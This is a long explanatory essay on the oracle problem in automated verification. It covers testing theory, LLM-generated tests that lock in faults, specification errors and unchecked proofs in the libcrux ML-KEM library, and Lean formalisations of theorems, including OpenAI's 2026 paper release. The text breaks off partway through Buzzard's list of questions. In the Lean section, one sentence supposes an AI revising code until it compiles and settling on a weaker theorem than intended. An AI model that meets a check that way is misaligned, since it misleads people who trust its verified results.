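# The oracle problem in automated verification: who defines correctness, what counts as evidence, and who answers when the standard is wrong

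## What an oracle is and how it can be wrong

The oracle problem is the difficulty of finding a reliable standard for judging whether a result is correct. The name comes from software testing, where an oracle is whatever a check relies on to tell correct results from incorrect ones. It can be a specification (a statement of what a system must do), a set of tests, a reference answer, a vote, or a person's judgement. Programmers met the problem first, but it arises wherever people use a machine to judge correctness. Proof checkers, coding benchmarks and accounting systems all judge results against some standard, and their verdicts are only as reliable as that standard.

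Any automated verdict involves three things: the artefact being judged, the oracle, which is the standard it is judged against, and the checker, which is the program or procedure that compares the two and returns pass or fail. People often confuse the checker with the oracle because both often sit in the same line of code. For example, a test of a sorting function might feed it the list 3, 1, 2 and compare the result with 1, 2, 3. The function is the artefact, the code that runs it and compares the two lists is the checker, and the list 1, 2, 3 is the oracle. If someone mistyped the oracle as 1, 3, 2, the checker would still compare the lists correctly, but it would fail a function that sorts correctly.

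An oracle can be wrong in two ways. It can pass something that does not meet the real need, which is a false accept, or fail something that does, which is a false reject. Cem Kaner, who teaches software testing, calls these the miss and the false alarm in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*. He also thinks "oracle" is an apt name because many characters in Greek tragedy misread an oracle and come to grief, though the term's inventor may not have had this in mind.

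### The term and its formal definition

Howden (1978), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing*, was the first to use the term "test oracle". Three years later he described it as "an external mechanism which can be used to check test output for correctness". His examples were tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results and informal descriptions of the design. The tester Michael Bolton quotes this description on his blog, DevelopSense, and objects that output is correct only relative to some model, theory or principle.

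Elaine Weyuker challenged another assumption, that testers have an oracle. In "On Testing Non-testable Programs" (1982), she argued that one is rarely available in practice and that often none exists. Her hardest cases were programs that people write to find an answer they don't already know. A tester in that position can compare the program with a second one written independently, or use a partial oracle, which rules out some wrong answers without supplying the right one. Kaner gives the example of 1.465732 × 2.74312. Hardly anyone knows the product offhand, but everyone can see that it is not 7,000,000. The same rough judgement would also accept 4.1, although the correct value is about 4.02.

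*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), the standard survey of the subject, gives a formal definition of a test oracle. Testing a system means applying a stimulus and observing the response. A test oracle is a function D that takes a sequence of stimuli and responses and returns true or false. For a program that squares its input i, D returns true when the output equals i². The function is partial: it returns nothing for some sequences, so an oracle may not cover a situation that nobody foresaw. A probabilistic version returns a number between 0 and 1.

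Barr and colleagues then set D beside an imaginary oracle G, the "ground truth", which covers every case and always gives the right answer. Outside trivial cases nobody has G, but it allows two definitions, for any test sequence a:

- D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), so that everything it accepts is correct.
- D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), so that it accepts everything that is correct.

An unsound oracle produces false accepts, and an incomplete one produces false rejects. "The Oracle Problem in Software Testing: A Survey" states that, in general, no oracle can be both sound and complete. In everyday use, "ground truth" means the answers that a check treats as correct, whether or not they are. That usage is convenient, but it applies the survey's term for G, the oracle that is always right, to D, the oracle actually in use.

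In *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011) distinguish an oracle from a specification, by which they mean the software's true requirements, which any written document may get wrong. Whether a program is correct on a given test depends on the program, the test and this ideal specification. They define an oracle, however, as a relation between tests and programs only, so whoever builds one has to approximate the ideal specification. The older theory of testing they were correcting required only that an oracle pass correct programs, so an oracle that passed every program would meet the requirement.

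In their survey, Barr and colleagues distinguish four classes of oracle by where their approximation of correctness comes from. A specified oracle rests on a formal statement of intended behaviour, such as a mathematical model or an assertion (a condition that a programmer writes into the code and the machine tests as it runs). A derived oracle rests on some other artefact, perhaps an earlier version of the program, its documentation, or a record of past runs. An implicit oracle rests on the general knowledge that certain events, such as crashes, are nearly always faults, although a crash is the desired result in a system designed to find crashes. When none of these works, a human oracle judges the output. Of the 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 that the survey covers, 317 concern specified oracles, 245 derived ones, 76 implicit ones, and 56 ways of coping without an automated oracle. Those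 proportions reflect researchers' interests, but Barr and colleagues note that most industrial testing had no formal specification to consult, and testers checked results by hand.

Large language models (LLMs) have since added a source that the four classes leave out. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies in which a model either writes the oracle or acts as one. The verdict rests mainly on a description of intended behaviour in 35 of them, on the code or its existing tests in 17, and only on what the model learned in training in another 17. Slightly more than half of the 83 use no specification. Mughal and Bilal give the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. A test that expects "false" for 1900 may encode the written rule about centuries or a model's guess, and the code looks the same either way. They therefore separate the source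 of a verdict's authority from the mechanism that computes it. The term "LLM as a judge" refers only to the mechanism, since the judging model may be applying a written requirement or its own recollection.

### Sorting, verification and validation

A standard can easily sound reasonable and still accept a wrong program. Most people asked to specify a sorting function will say that its output must be in ascending order, with each item less than or equal to the next. A program that discards its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no neighbouring items to be out of order. A checker will pass the program on every input, and a mathematician could even soundly prove that it satisfies the specification.

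The missing clause is that the output must be a rearrangement of the input, with each value appearing as many times as it does in the input. If the clause required only that the same values appear, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and pass.

*LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) takes the example further. Suppose the function must also leave its input unchanged. A test that inspects only the returned list can run every line of the code without checking this requirement, because detecting a change requires a copy of the input from before the run. A test can also be too strict. If the items are records sorted by surname and two people are called Smith, a test that expects one particular Smith first will fail a correct program, unless the requirement specifies how to order ties.

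Engineers would say that the empty-list program passes verification and fails validation. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification meets the need. The usual source for the distinction is Boehm (1984), *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*. *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* quotes his two questions, "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation. Steve Easterbrook drafted definitions of the two terms for a NASA software-assurance facility in the 1990s and reprints them in *the difference between verification and validation* (2010). He wrote there that verification helps to establish quality but "will not ensure that the system is useful".

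Validation checks whether the oracle is correct, which verification assumes. Only verification is suited to full automation, because automating the validation of a standard requires a second standard to compare it with, and someone then has to vouch for that second standard.

A verdict also depends on things the check does not examine, which together make up its trusted base. A clear example is seL4, the innermost part of an operating system, which its developers proved correct with a proof assistant (software for writing proofs that a machine can check). Their article *seL4* says they assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and start-up code were correct. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* puts the start-up code omitted from the proof at about 1,200 lines and adds management of the processor's caches to these assumptions.

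The team later shrank the trusted base by extending the proof to the binary code that the machine executes, so nobody has to trust the compiler. seL4 also uses a proof assistant designed to minimize the code that users must take on faith. The developers also proved that the specification implies certain security properties, which amounts to checking one standard against another. Yet seL4 still warns that users may have expectations that the proved properties do not capture. Shrinking the trusted base cannot rule this out, because the mismatch is with what people wanted from the system.

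### Ways an oracle fails

The simplest way an oracle can be wrong is to give an incorrect expected output. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) reports an experiment in which two small open models, of 7 and 9 billion parameters, wrote the expected outputs for programming tasks. The experiment counted only inputs on which every available accepted solution ran and agreed, which should favour easy cases. Even so, the models' expected outputs matched the agreed ones only 28% to 59% of the time, depending on the model and the set of tasks. Every expected output matched in only 2.5% to 11.5% of test suites. Both models are far below the frontier, so these results can't be assumed to hold for the strongest systems, but they do show what can happen when someone uses whatever model is at hand to write expected outputs. Bolton mentions two other sources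 of error, reference documents that nobody has updated and experts who have forgotten something.

An oracle that is too weak, such as "ascending order", passes programs it should fail. Kaner relays an example from the tester Doug Hoffman, in which a program adds 2 and 2 and returns 4 but takes ten hours. Even if the oracle also checks a time limit, the program may corrupt the memory, delete a file, or send something to the printer. Hoffman concluded that no one can specify the complete state in which a test should leave a machine, so every oracle is incomplete in this sense. Bolton gives a similar example of a calculator that gets the sum right but displays it in white on a white background.

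An oracle that is too strict makes the opposite error and rejects acceptable results. Staats and colleagues imagine an oracle that expects 1⅓ and rejects a program for returning 1.3334, although the application needs no greater accuracy. In Mughal and Bilal's review, 38 of the 83 studies report weak or missing assertions and 11 report over-strict ones. Mughal and Bilal caution that how often these failures are reported may not match how often they occur. If the reports are biased, they probably miss more of the weak oracles, because someone who believes the program is right has reason to question a false reject, while a false accept gives nobody a reason to look.

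An oracle can also go wrong because its source is ambiguous. Barr and colleagues observe that documentation, the most common written source for an oracle, is often partial and ambiguous because people write it for other people to read. For example, "Sort the names in ascending order" is ambiguous if the list contains both "Zoe" and "adam". Many computer character codes place every capital letter before every small one, which puts Zoe first, whereas a telephone directory would put her last. Two testers could defensibly build contradictory oracles from that sentence, and whether a program passes would then depend on which of them wrote the test.

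The remaining failure is circularity, where the oracle is derived from what it is supposed to judge. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024), a model classified test assertions as correct or incorrect while it could see the code. It was worse at recognising correct assertions when the code contained a bug. Its explanations showed that this happened because it treated what the code did as what the code should do.

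Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often tests generated from faulty code enforce the fault. Regression tests record a program's current behavior so that developers can detect when a later change breaks something. The researchers took 145 past changes to three open-source scientific and data-analysis projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and planted faults that the projects' own tests did not catch. A language model then wrote tests from the faulty code, without access to the correct version. Between 8% and 17% of the tests enforced the fault, passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still enforced the fault.

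The experiment used artificial faults and simulated a developer who accepts every test without reading it, so the percentages are not estimates for a careful team. But the experiment was more favorable than practice in one respect, because existing tools keep only tests that pass on the current code and would have discarded the few that revealed a fault.

Human review is the obvious remedy, and Charoosaei and colleagues recommend it, but it is imperfect. Barr and colleagues cite a study in which people misjudged half of the incorrect rules that a tool had inferred about a program from its past runs. Circularity can also be hard to trace. Liang and colleagues point out that if one model writes a description of faulty code and a second model writes tests from that description alone, the tests still derive from the faulty code.

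### What a pass is worth

In a hypothetical example, an oracle checks 1,000 programs, 300 of which are correct. It accepts 90% of the correct programs and 10% of the incorrect ones, or 270 correct programs and 70 incorrect ones, so 21% of the 340 programs it accepts are incorrect. If only 30 of the 1,000 programs were correct, the same oracle would accept 27 correct programs and 97 incorrect ones, so 78% of the programs it accepted would be incorrect.

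| | 300 correct | 30 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs that pass | 270 | 27 |
| Incorrect programs that pass | 70 | 97 |
| All passes | 340 | 124 |
| Share of passes that are wrong | 21% | 78% |

The oracle is as accurate as before, but most of its passes are now wrong. In general, if p is the share of submissions that are correct, a is the rate at which the oracle accepts correct submissions, and b is the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones, the share of passes that are wrong is b(1 − p) / (ap + b(1 − p)).

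When correct work is rare, the share of passes that are wrong depends far more on b, the fraction of incorrect programs the oracle passes, than on a, the fraction of correct programs it passes. In the second case, raising a to 100% reduces the share of wrong passes only from 78% to 76%. To bring it back to 21%, the oracle would have to pass about 7 of the 970 incorrect programs instead of 97.

Repeated attempts make it more likely that at least one incorrect attempt will pass. If each incorrect attempt had an independent 10% chance of passing, someone who submitted ten would get at least one through 65% of the time. Real oracles' errors are not random like this. The empty-list program passes the ascending-order check every time, so b is 100% for anyone who has found that gap, by luck or by searching.

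In practice people seldom know a or b, because measuring them requires knowing which submissions are correct, and the oracle was meant to determine that. Planting faults on purpose gives a partial estimate, but only 13 of the 83 studies in Mughal and Bilal's review did this to test the oracle itself. Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one would cite to defend any given verdict.

An oracle therefore raises questions about people as well as software: who chose it, whether they knew they were choosing one, what counts as evidence for it, who can contest it, and who is responsible for the damage if it is wrong. The answers are bleak for the fault-enforcing tests of Charoosaei and colleagues. A model set the standard, using the code before and after a faulty change as evidence. The first person who could object is a programmer who later repairs the fault and sees a test fail as a result, and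 nobody in particular is responsible for any damage before then.

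## A verified cryptographic library with a wrong specification

The oracles in Charoosaei and colleagues' experiment were circular because a model could derive them only from the code. Cryptographers are usually better off because they have a public standard before programmers write the code. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published one, FIPS 203. It defines ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key and should withstand attack by a quantum computer.

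The open-source library libcrux includes an implementation of ML-KEM in Rust. Its developer, the Paris firm Cryspen, advertised the code as formally verified, meaning that a machine had checked a proof that the code computes what it should. Firefox, OpenSSH and Signal use it, according to slides that Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, prepared for the OpenSSL Conference. In February 2026 the consultancy Symbolic Software reported that the specification behind the proofs was wrong in two places where the code was right, and that another proof relied on a false statement.

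### From the standard to the proof

A proof checker can't use FIPS 203 directly, because the standard consists of prose, formulas and pseudocode. Cryspen's developers therefore rewrote it as a formal specification in F*, a language for writing programs and proving theorems about them. A tool called hax translates the Rust code into F* too, and annotations on the Rust functions state what each should return in terms of the specification. F* then passes the resulting claims to an automatic solver, which either proves them or fails.

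The code's correctness therefore depends on two oracles. F* checks the code against the transcription, and a person has to check the transcription against FIPS 203. The rest of the trusted base, including hax, F* itself and the Rust compiler, also has to work.

### The decompression error

ML-KEM does its arithmetic on whole numbers from 0 to 3328, wrapping round at 3329. To keep messages short, the sender compresses each number to d bits, and the receiver decompresses it to something close to the original. FIPS 203 defines decompression of an input y as 3329y / 2^d, rounded to the nearest whole number. Computers usually divide whole numbers by dropping the remainder, so a programmer who wants the nearest whole number adds half the divisor first. With ⌊ ⌋ meaning "round down", the two formulas are:

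- FIPS 203: ⌊(3329y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋
- libcrux's specification: ⌊(3329y + 1664) / 2^d⌋

The number 1664 is half of 3329, rounded down. It is the right number to add in compression, which divides by 3329, and Symbolic Software concludes that the author used the same constant for both functions. When d is 1 and y is 1, the specification gives (3329 + 1664) / 2, or 2496 after rounding down, and the standard gives (3329 + 1) / 2 = 1665. ML-KEM uses five values of d:

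| d | Specification, y = 0 | Standard, y = 0 | Specification, y = 1 | Standard, y = 1 | Inputs on which they differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 832 | 0 | 2496 | 1665 | 2 of 2 |
| 4 | 104 | 0 | 312 | 208 | 16 of 16 |
| 5 | 52 | 0 | 156 | 104 | 32 of 32 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1,024 of 1,024 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 640 of 2,048 |

At d = 11 the two added constants, 1664 and 1024, differ by less than the divisor, so the formulas usually agree. Someone who tried only 0 and 1 would have found nothing wrong, but an input of 2 gives 4 instead of 3.

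A natural sanity check is to decompress a number y, compress the result, and see whether y comes back. This would not have revealed the error at any value of d, because the wrong formula passes the check just as the standard's does. If r is the wrong result, then 2^d × r lies between 3329y + 1665 − 2^d and 3329y + 1664. Compression adds 1664 to 2^d × r, divides by 3329 and rounds down. Since 2^d is at most 2,048, the answer is always y.

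The wrong results leave no margin for error. At d = 1, decompression turns each bit of the message into a number. A 0 should become 0 and a 1 should become 1665, which are about as far apart as two numbers can be when the arithmetic wraps round. Encryption then adds small random errors, and the receiver works out which of the two numbers is nearer. The specification's values, 832 and 2496, are each the last number that still yields the right bit, so an error of +1 flips either of them. A program that followed the specification would have garbled its messages. libcrux's Rust code used the correct formula, so its users' messages were not affected.

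### Two more errors, and why none surfaced

The specification also left a step out of encryption. To multiply polynomials quickly, ML-KEM first converts them with the number-theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform. A program must convert the product back before adding anything in ordinary form to it. A ciphertext has two parts, u and v, and FIPS 203 requires the inverse transform for both. The F* specification applied it only for u, so in computing v it added polynomials in ordinary form to a product that was still in transformed form. The Rust code did apply the inverse transform for v, and the English comment above the function describes the computation correctly, but the function's formal annotation repeats the specification's mistake.

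The remaining error was in a lemma, a small theorem used to prove a larger one. The lemma was about a function that reads 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4095, but it stated that each number fits in a single bit. The equivalent lemmas for 1, 4 and 10 bits in the same file were correct. Symbolic Software thinks a developer copied the 1-bit version and forgot to change the bound.

F* would have rejected that lemma if anyone had run the check. It would also have rejected any proof that the Rust encryption code matches the specification, because the two compute different functions. Nobody could have completed such a proof while the code followed FIPS 203, so Symbolic Software can't be right here that even complete proofs would only have shown the code to be correct against the wrong definition. The solver would have rejected correct code, and that false reject would have pointed developers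 to the specification.

The build did not check these proofs, so no developer saw a failure. F* lets people "admit" a claim, or accept it without proof, which is useful while a proof is unfinished. libcrux's build files listed whole modules to admit, including the module for ML-KEM encryption. The module with the false lemma was on another list, of modules that were slow to check. The build admitted those too unless someone changed a setting, and Symbolic Software searched the repository and found nothing that changed it. A proof procedure that the lemma relied on also accepted every claim when F* ran in its "lax" mode.

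Meanwhile, Cryspen's status file listed both modules as "yes" for correctness. The header of the file containing the lemma gave its status as "Lax". The package's README, as Rust Digger's *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024) reproduces it, named serialization (the code that packs and unpacks numbers) and the high-level algorithms among the verified parts. The errors were in those parts, so the documentation would have misled a careful user.

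Symbolic Software traced both specification errors to the first version of the file, which Bhargavan added in August 2024, so the errors lasted about 18 months. A change in March 2025, described as removing an admitted claim, introduced the false lemma.

### Thirteen vulnerabilities and where they were

Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software wrote up the findings in *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026). The paper reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, another Cryspen library. Nine were in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi uses the title phrase to mean the gap between what a project claims to have verified and what it has actually verified.

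The fourth error in the specifications and proofs concerned ML-DSA, the companion standard for digital signatures. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) describes it as a wrong specification that led to unsound proofs for AVX2, a set of fast processor instructions. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, a summary of Kobeissi's paper, explains that the specification squared a number instead of multiplying it by a second number.

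The ML-KEM errors changed nothing that the software computed, so "vulnerability" overstates them. The faults in unverified code were more dangerous. An inconsistency in byte order caused decryption failures in Signal. In hpke-rs, the counter that supplies a fresh number for each encryption returned to zero after 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) messages and began to repeat. An attacker can exploit the repetition to read messages and forge new ones. RustSec (2026), the public register of security flaws in Rust packages, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10.

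Kobeissi sorts the thirteen into five types of failure, which Red Sky Alliance sets out:

- Processor instructions behave differently from the model of them in the proofs.
- Higher-level code that calls a verified function omits a check or mishandles an error.
- A specification is consistent but lacks a rule that real uses need, such as the requirement in some cryptocurrencies that each signature have only one valid form.
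- The code that joins verified parts together does so in the wrong order or uses the wrong variable.
- The specification or the proof is itself wrong.

Only the last of these is an error in something F* was supposed to check or check against. The missing rule repeats the empty-list problem from the sorting example.

Kobeissi compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found the same five types in both. He attributes the difference between the libraries to management. Amazon's developers state that they have verified only parts of their library, run the proofs automatically on every change, and keep machine-readable records of what they have proved for which platform. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) report that the proofs for Amazon's ML-KEM show that core assembly routines produce correct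 results, but show only that the C code uses memory safely and that its integers do not overflow.

More than two-thirds of the thirteen bugs Kobeissi discusses were outside the proofs, though the thirteen are not a random sample of bugs in verified software. A buyer who wants to know how a verified product will fail should probably start by examining the unverified part.

### Bhargavan's account

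Bhargavan (2026) says much the same in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, which he published on 12 February 2026 in response to Symbolic Software's first reports. Symbolic Software announced the three ML-KEM errors later that day. Bhargavan argues that proofs can eliminate whole classes of bugs from large parts of a program, so that testers and reviewers can concentrate on the rest. He never took verified software to be free of bugs, and he lists what a user still has to trust.

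His main evidence is HACL*, an older library that his former team at the French institute Inria built with Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University. Its 245,000 lines of F* generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly, and libcrux still uses some of that code. Over nine years, most of the bugs that users found were in about 1,800 lines of unverified C that adapt the library to different platforms. The developers twice found an error in a specification.

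Those two errors were worse in one respect than the ones in libcrux. Bhargavan writes that the team had to change the code and the proofs as well as the specifications, so the code must have been proved to match a wrong specification, which is a false accept. Two known errors in nine years is a good record for a library of that size, though others may have gone unnoticed.

Bhargavan describes libcrux as young and not yet fully verified. He advises prospective users to talk to the developers first, and the project's front page (Docs.rs, *libcrux*) gives the same advice about production use. He acknowledges two recent bugs, one in a fallback for a platform-specific instruction and the other in an unverified wrapper around HACL* code. He says he wrote the fallback himself, and the modern Arm machines he tested on never ran it. He also says that Cryspen does not prove the compiled program safe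 from side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from things like how long a computation takes. In his conference slides, though, he credits the verification of libcrux with uncovering KyberSlash, a timing flaw in several other implementations.

He then writes that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". This may still be literally true, because the Rust code was right where the specification was wrong, and the modules in question were not verified, since nobody had checked their proofs. But on that reading, Cryspen's documentation was wrong to list those modules as verified. Bhargavan also says that every change must "reverify all the code" before it goes in, which seems inconsistent with a build that skipped the slow modules by default. He had begun to revise the documentation that week.

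Both parties have a commercial interest. Symbolic Software sells security audits, and its post about the three errors ends with an invitation to hire it. Cryspen sells support for libcrux and lists verification as the first benefit on the product's page. The page now says that verification removes bugs from "large sections of its codebase".

Symbolic Software says that Cryspen blocked its GitHub account, closed its proposed fixes, and merged the same fixes under the chief executive's name four days later. Symbolic Software (2026) also complained that the only notice of the fallback bug, which had produced wrong outputs on some platforms, was a RustSec entry that most developers would never see. Others objected to Kobeissi's conduct. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that takes Kobeissi's side, reports that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda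 told The Register the campaign looked increasingly like harassment of open-source maintainers. Valsorda still thought the repeating counter seemed to be a valid security issue.

Cryspen did later answer for the faults in running code. According to flyingpenguin, Bhargavan told The Register in March that "we did not do great with these advisories", and Cryspen then submitted its own advisories. The one for hpke-rs, in GCVE's *GHSA-g433-pq76-6cmf*, credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the bugs. DevGuard's *CVE-2026-76234* (2026) records another in August for three libcrux packages. By then Cryspen had split. According to Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026), a new company, CE Labs, would build cryptographic software, while Bhargavan would lead Cryspen and its work on verification tools.

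Advisories tell users that their software is faulty and that they should update it. When the specification is wrong but the code is correct, users have nothing to update, so the advisory system has no obvious place for the error. The error misled the people who chose libcrux because of its proofs.

### When the proofs do run

Checking every proof would have exposed the errors in ML-KEM. It would not show whether the F* version of a program behaves like the Rust version, a question Kobeissi (2026) examines in *Verification Facade*. Hax translates Rust into F* in 35 steps, none of them verified. Kobeissi wrote five small cryptographic programs to show how the result can mislead. All five compile, pass functional tests and go through hax without a warning.

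He groups the gaps into three classes. In the first, the translation changes the meaning of the program. For example, F* treats an overflowing sum as an error, whereas Rust code compiled for release silently lets the number wrap round. In the second, the F* libraries name an operation without defining it. They declare that rotating the bits of a number yields another number, but not which one, so F* cannot distinguish a rotation by 16 places from a rotation by 15. The third class is facts that a programmer tells F* to assume. If one of them is false, F* can prove anything from it.

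Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* reports that three of the five programs passed full checking. The other two failed because of an unrelated limitation in F*. Kobeissi calls the verification a facade rather than theatre because someone does run the proofs, but the proofs cover less than they seem to.

He built these demonstrations to fit the gaps, and they don't show that libcrux contains such faults. He also confirmed that hax handles simple code correctly, such as loops with a fixed number of steps and arithmetic with explicit bounds. Still, a programmer who relies on an unproved assumption has in effect made it part of the oracle, and a reviewer who reads only the specification won't see it.

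### Test vectors as a second oracle

Test vectors, which are published inputs paired with their expected outputs, are a second oracle for the ML-KEM standard. They do not depend on Cryspen's transcription of the standard, so the same error is unlikely to appear in both. Bhargavan says that Cryspen automatically runs standard vectors on libcrux's algorithms, including a set from Project Wycheproof, which collects inputs that have caused errors in cryptographic software before. Code that followed the wrong specification would have failed these tests, so they are good evidence that the code was right all along.

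Comparing libraries gives more evidence. In *Roughly one in twelve*, the security researcher bshastry fed the same inputs to libcrux and four other ML-KEM libraries, including those behind Chrome and Amazon's key-management service. In about 181 million calls, libcrux never disagreed with the others. bshastry warns against reading too much into that number, because most of the inputs were random and five libraries that misread the standard in the same way would agree. He also tested compression and decompression on every possible input in two other libraries, but not in libcrux.

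Test vectors can miss errors too. Cryspen ran them on only a few mainstream platforms, so the faulty fallback went undetected. Test vectors also cover only a few inputs, while a proof covers them all. Ho and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, found an error that shows this while verifying an implementation of FrodoKEM, an alternative to ML-KEM. One function was supposed to return zero whenever two arrays differed, but it shifted a number by 8 bits instead of 16 and often returned something else. With an honest ciphertext the arrays are equal and the function works, so ordinary tests of encryption and decryption would pass.

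But the vectors could have caught the errors in libcrux's F* specification if someone had run them on it. Bhargavan describes running them on the code and does not mention running them on the specification. Both errors change the ciphertext for nearly every input, so a single official encryption example would very probably have exposed them. Running that example would have taken much less work than finishing the proofs.

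Ho and colleagues do run official test vectors on their specifications, to catch transcription mistakes. They work on SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, and use the proof assistant Lean instead of F*. They copy each standard line by line, including its clumsy loops, so that a reviewer can compare the two side by side. They also prove general properties of the specification, such as that decryption reverses encryption. libcrux's specification would not have satisfied that property, although it does satisfy the narrower one for compression.

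People still have to read the specification, but it is much shorter than the proofs. In Ho and colleagues' work on ML-KEM, the transcription of the standard takes 308 lines and the proofs about the code take more than 25,000. Lean checks the proofs, so a reviewer can concentrate on the 308 lines and on the theorems that connect them to the code. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), which proves security properties of Signal's compiled code, has a more extreme ratio. Its roughly 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor that people have to trust.

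Ho and colleagues treat the published standard as "the source of truth", and they do have to take some reference as correct. But NIST can also make mistakes. According to *Dependency-Aware ROM/CBD Correctness Bounds for ML-KEM-768 at the Heuristic Failure Scale* (2026), a paper on how often ML-KEM decryption fails, NIST's page for FIPS 203 carries a note that a future revision will correct an issue. If the correction affects the algorithms, someone will have to check every transcription again, including those that match the current text exactly.

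## Theorems checked in Lean: whether the formal statement matches the paper

Mathematicians who want a computer to check a theorem have to rewrite its informal text in a formal language, as Cryspen did with FIPS 203. Most use Lean, the proof assistant Ho and colleagues use to verify Microsoft's cryptographic code. Lean can check the proof but not whether the rewritten theorem matches the one in the paper.

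Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes how quickly this work has passed from people to AI. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and runs to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. Autoformalisation, the translation of mathematics into a formal language by AI, now produces far more Lean code than anyone can read.

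### What Lean checks

A theorem in Lean has a statement and a proof. Lean's kernel, a small core of the software, accepts the proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic. Acceptance establishes the formal statement "relative to the axioms and assumptions used" (Lee, 2026, *(auto)formalization, but why*).

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard shows how a formal statement can go wrong in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false. It makes the claim about all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement because it is grammatical.

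If a transcription error makes a theorem false, Lean will reject every attempted proof, and eventually someone will ask why. An error that makes the theorem weaker gives no such warning, because a weaker theorem is usually easier to prove. An AI system that keeps revising its code until something compiles could well end up with a weaker theorem than the one in the paper.

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately made an error of this second kind. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis took the even numbers n from 6 upwards, for which the conjecture requires two odd primes p and q with p + q = n, and replaced that equation with p + q − n = 0.

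In ordinary arithmetic the two conditions are the same. But Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero. The new condition holds whenever p + q is at most n, and the pair (3, 3) meets it every time:

| Target n | 6 − n, ordinary arithmetic | 6 − n, Lean's natural numbers | Does 3 + 3 equal n? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 8 | −2 | 0 | No |
| 20 | −14 | 0 | No |

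Karazoupis added no axioms, left no gaps in the proof and used Lean's standard definition of a prime. All six kernel checks he ran correctly accepted the proof, because it does prove the formal statement. He then tested the pair on 999,998 even numbers with exact arithmetic, and it gave the correct sum only for 6.

Lean's manual documents this behaviour of subtraction, and Karazoupis doesn't claim to have discovered it. An experienced user would probably notice the problem in a statement this short. Anyone else could find it by asking for the two primes that add up to 20. The online tool that reported the six acceptances also showed the mismatch at 20. But many theorems can't be tested this way, because they concern infinite objects or state that something exists without giving a way to find it.

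### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by its AI, about 45% of which included some Lean code. The papers involved 372 open problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of these problems and special cases of another 27%, and 42% came with a complete Lean certificate. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original ones, according to Leech and colleagues.

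A month later, Buzzard reported that for about 38 (13%) of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. It had only published some Lean code alongside each paper. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI released what it had while some of the translations were incomplete.

Buzzard's example is the paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The paper gives a proof of the conjecture in full generality, but the main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is Corollary 5.4, a different result that Buzzard considers impressive in itself. On the day his post appeared, the Mathstodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) wrote that the code for the paper on the homotopy hypothesis seemed to have the same gap.

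The general case of the conjecture in the Lech paper depends on the written proof, but a reader who knows only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily think that Lean had checked the conjecture. Written proofs in this release have had errors. OpenAI withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. Leech and colleagues counted another 14 proofs that needed repairs, which they regard as normal for mathematics at the frontier.

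It is also unclear who should answer for such errors. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, points out in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that every paper lists its author as "OpenAI". He objects that people called the problems solved on the day of release, before mathematicians could examine the solutions. Friedman believes theorems that Lean has verified, but he regards his belief as an appeal to authority.

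### Buzzard's four questions

Before anyone relies on the words "checked in Lean", Buzzard wants four questions answered:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not some other one?
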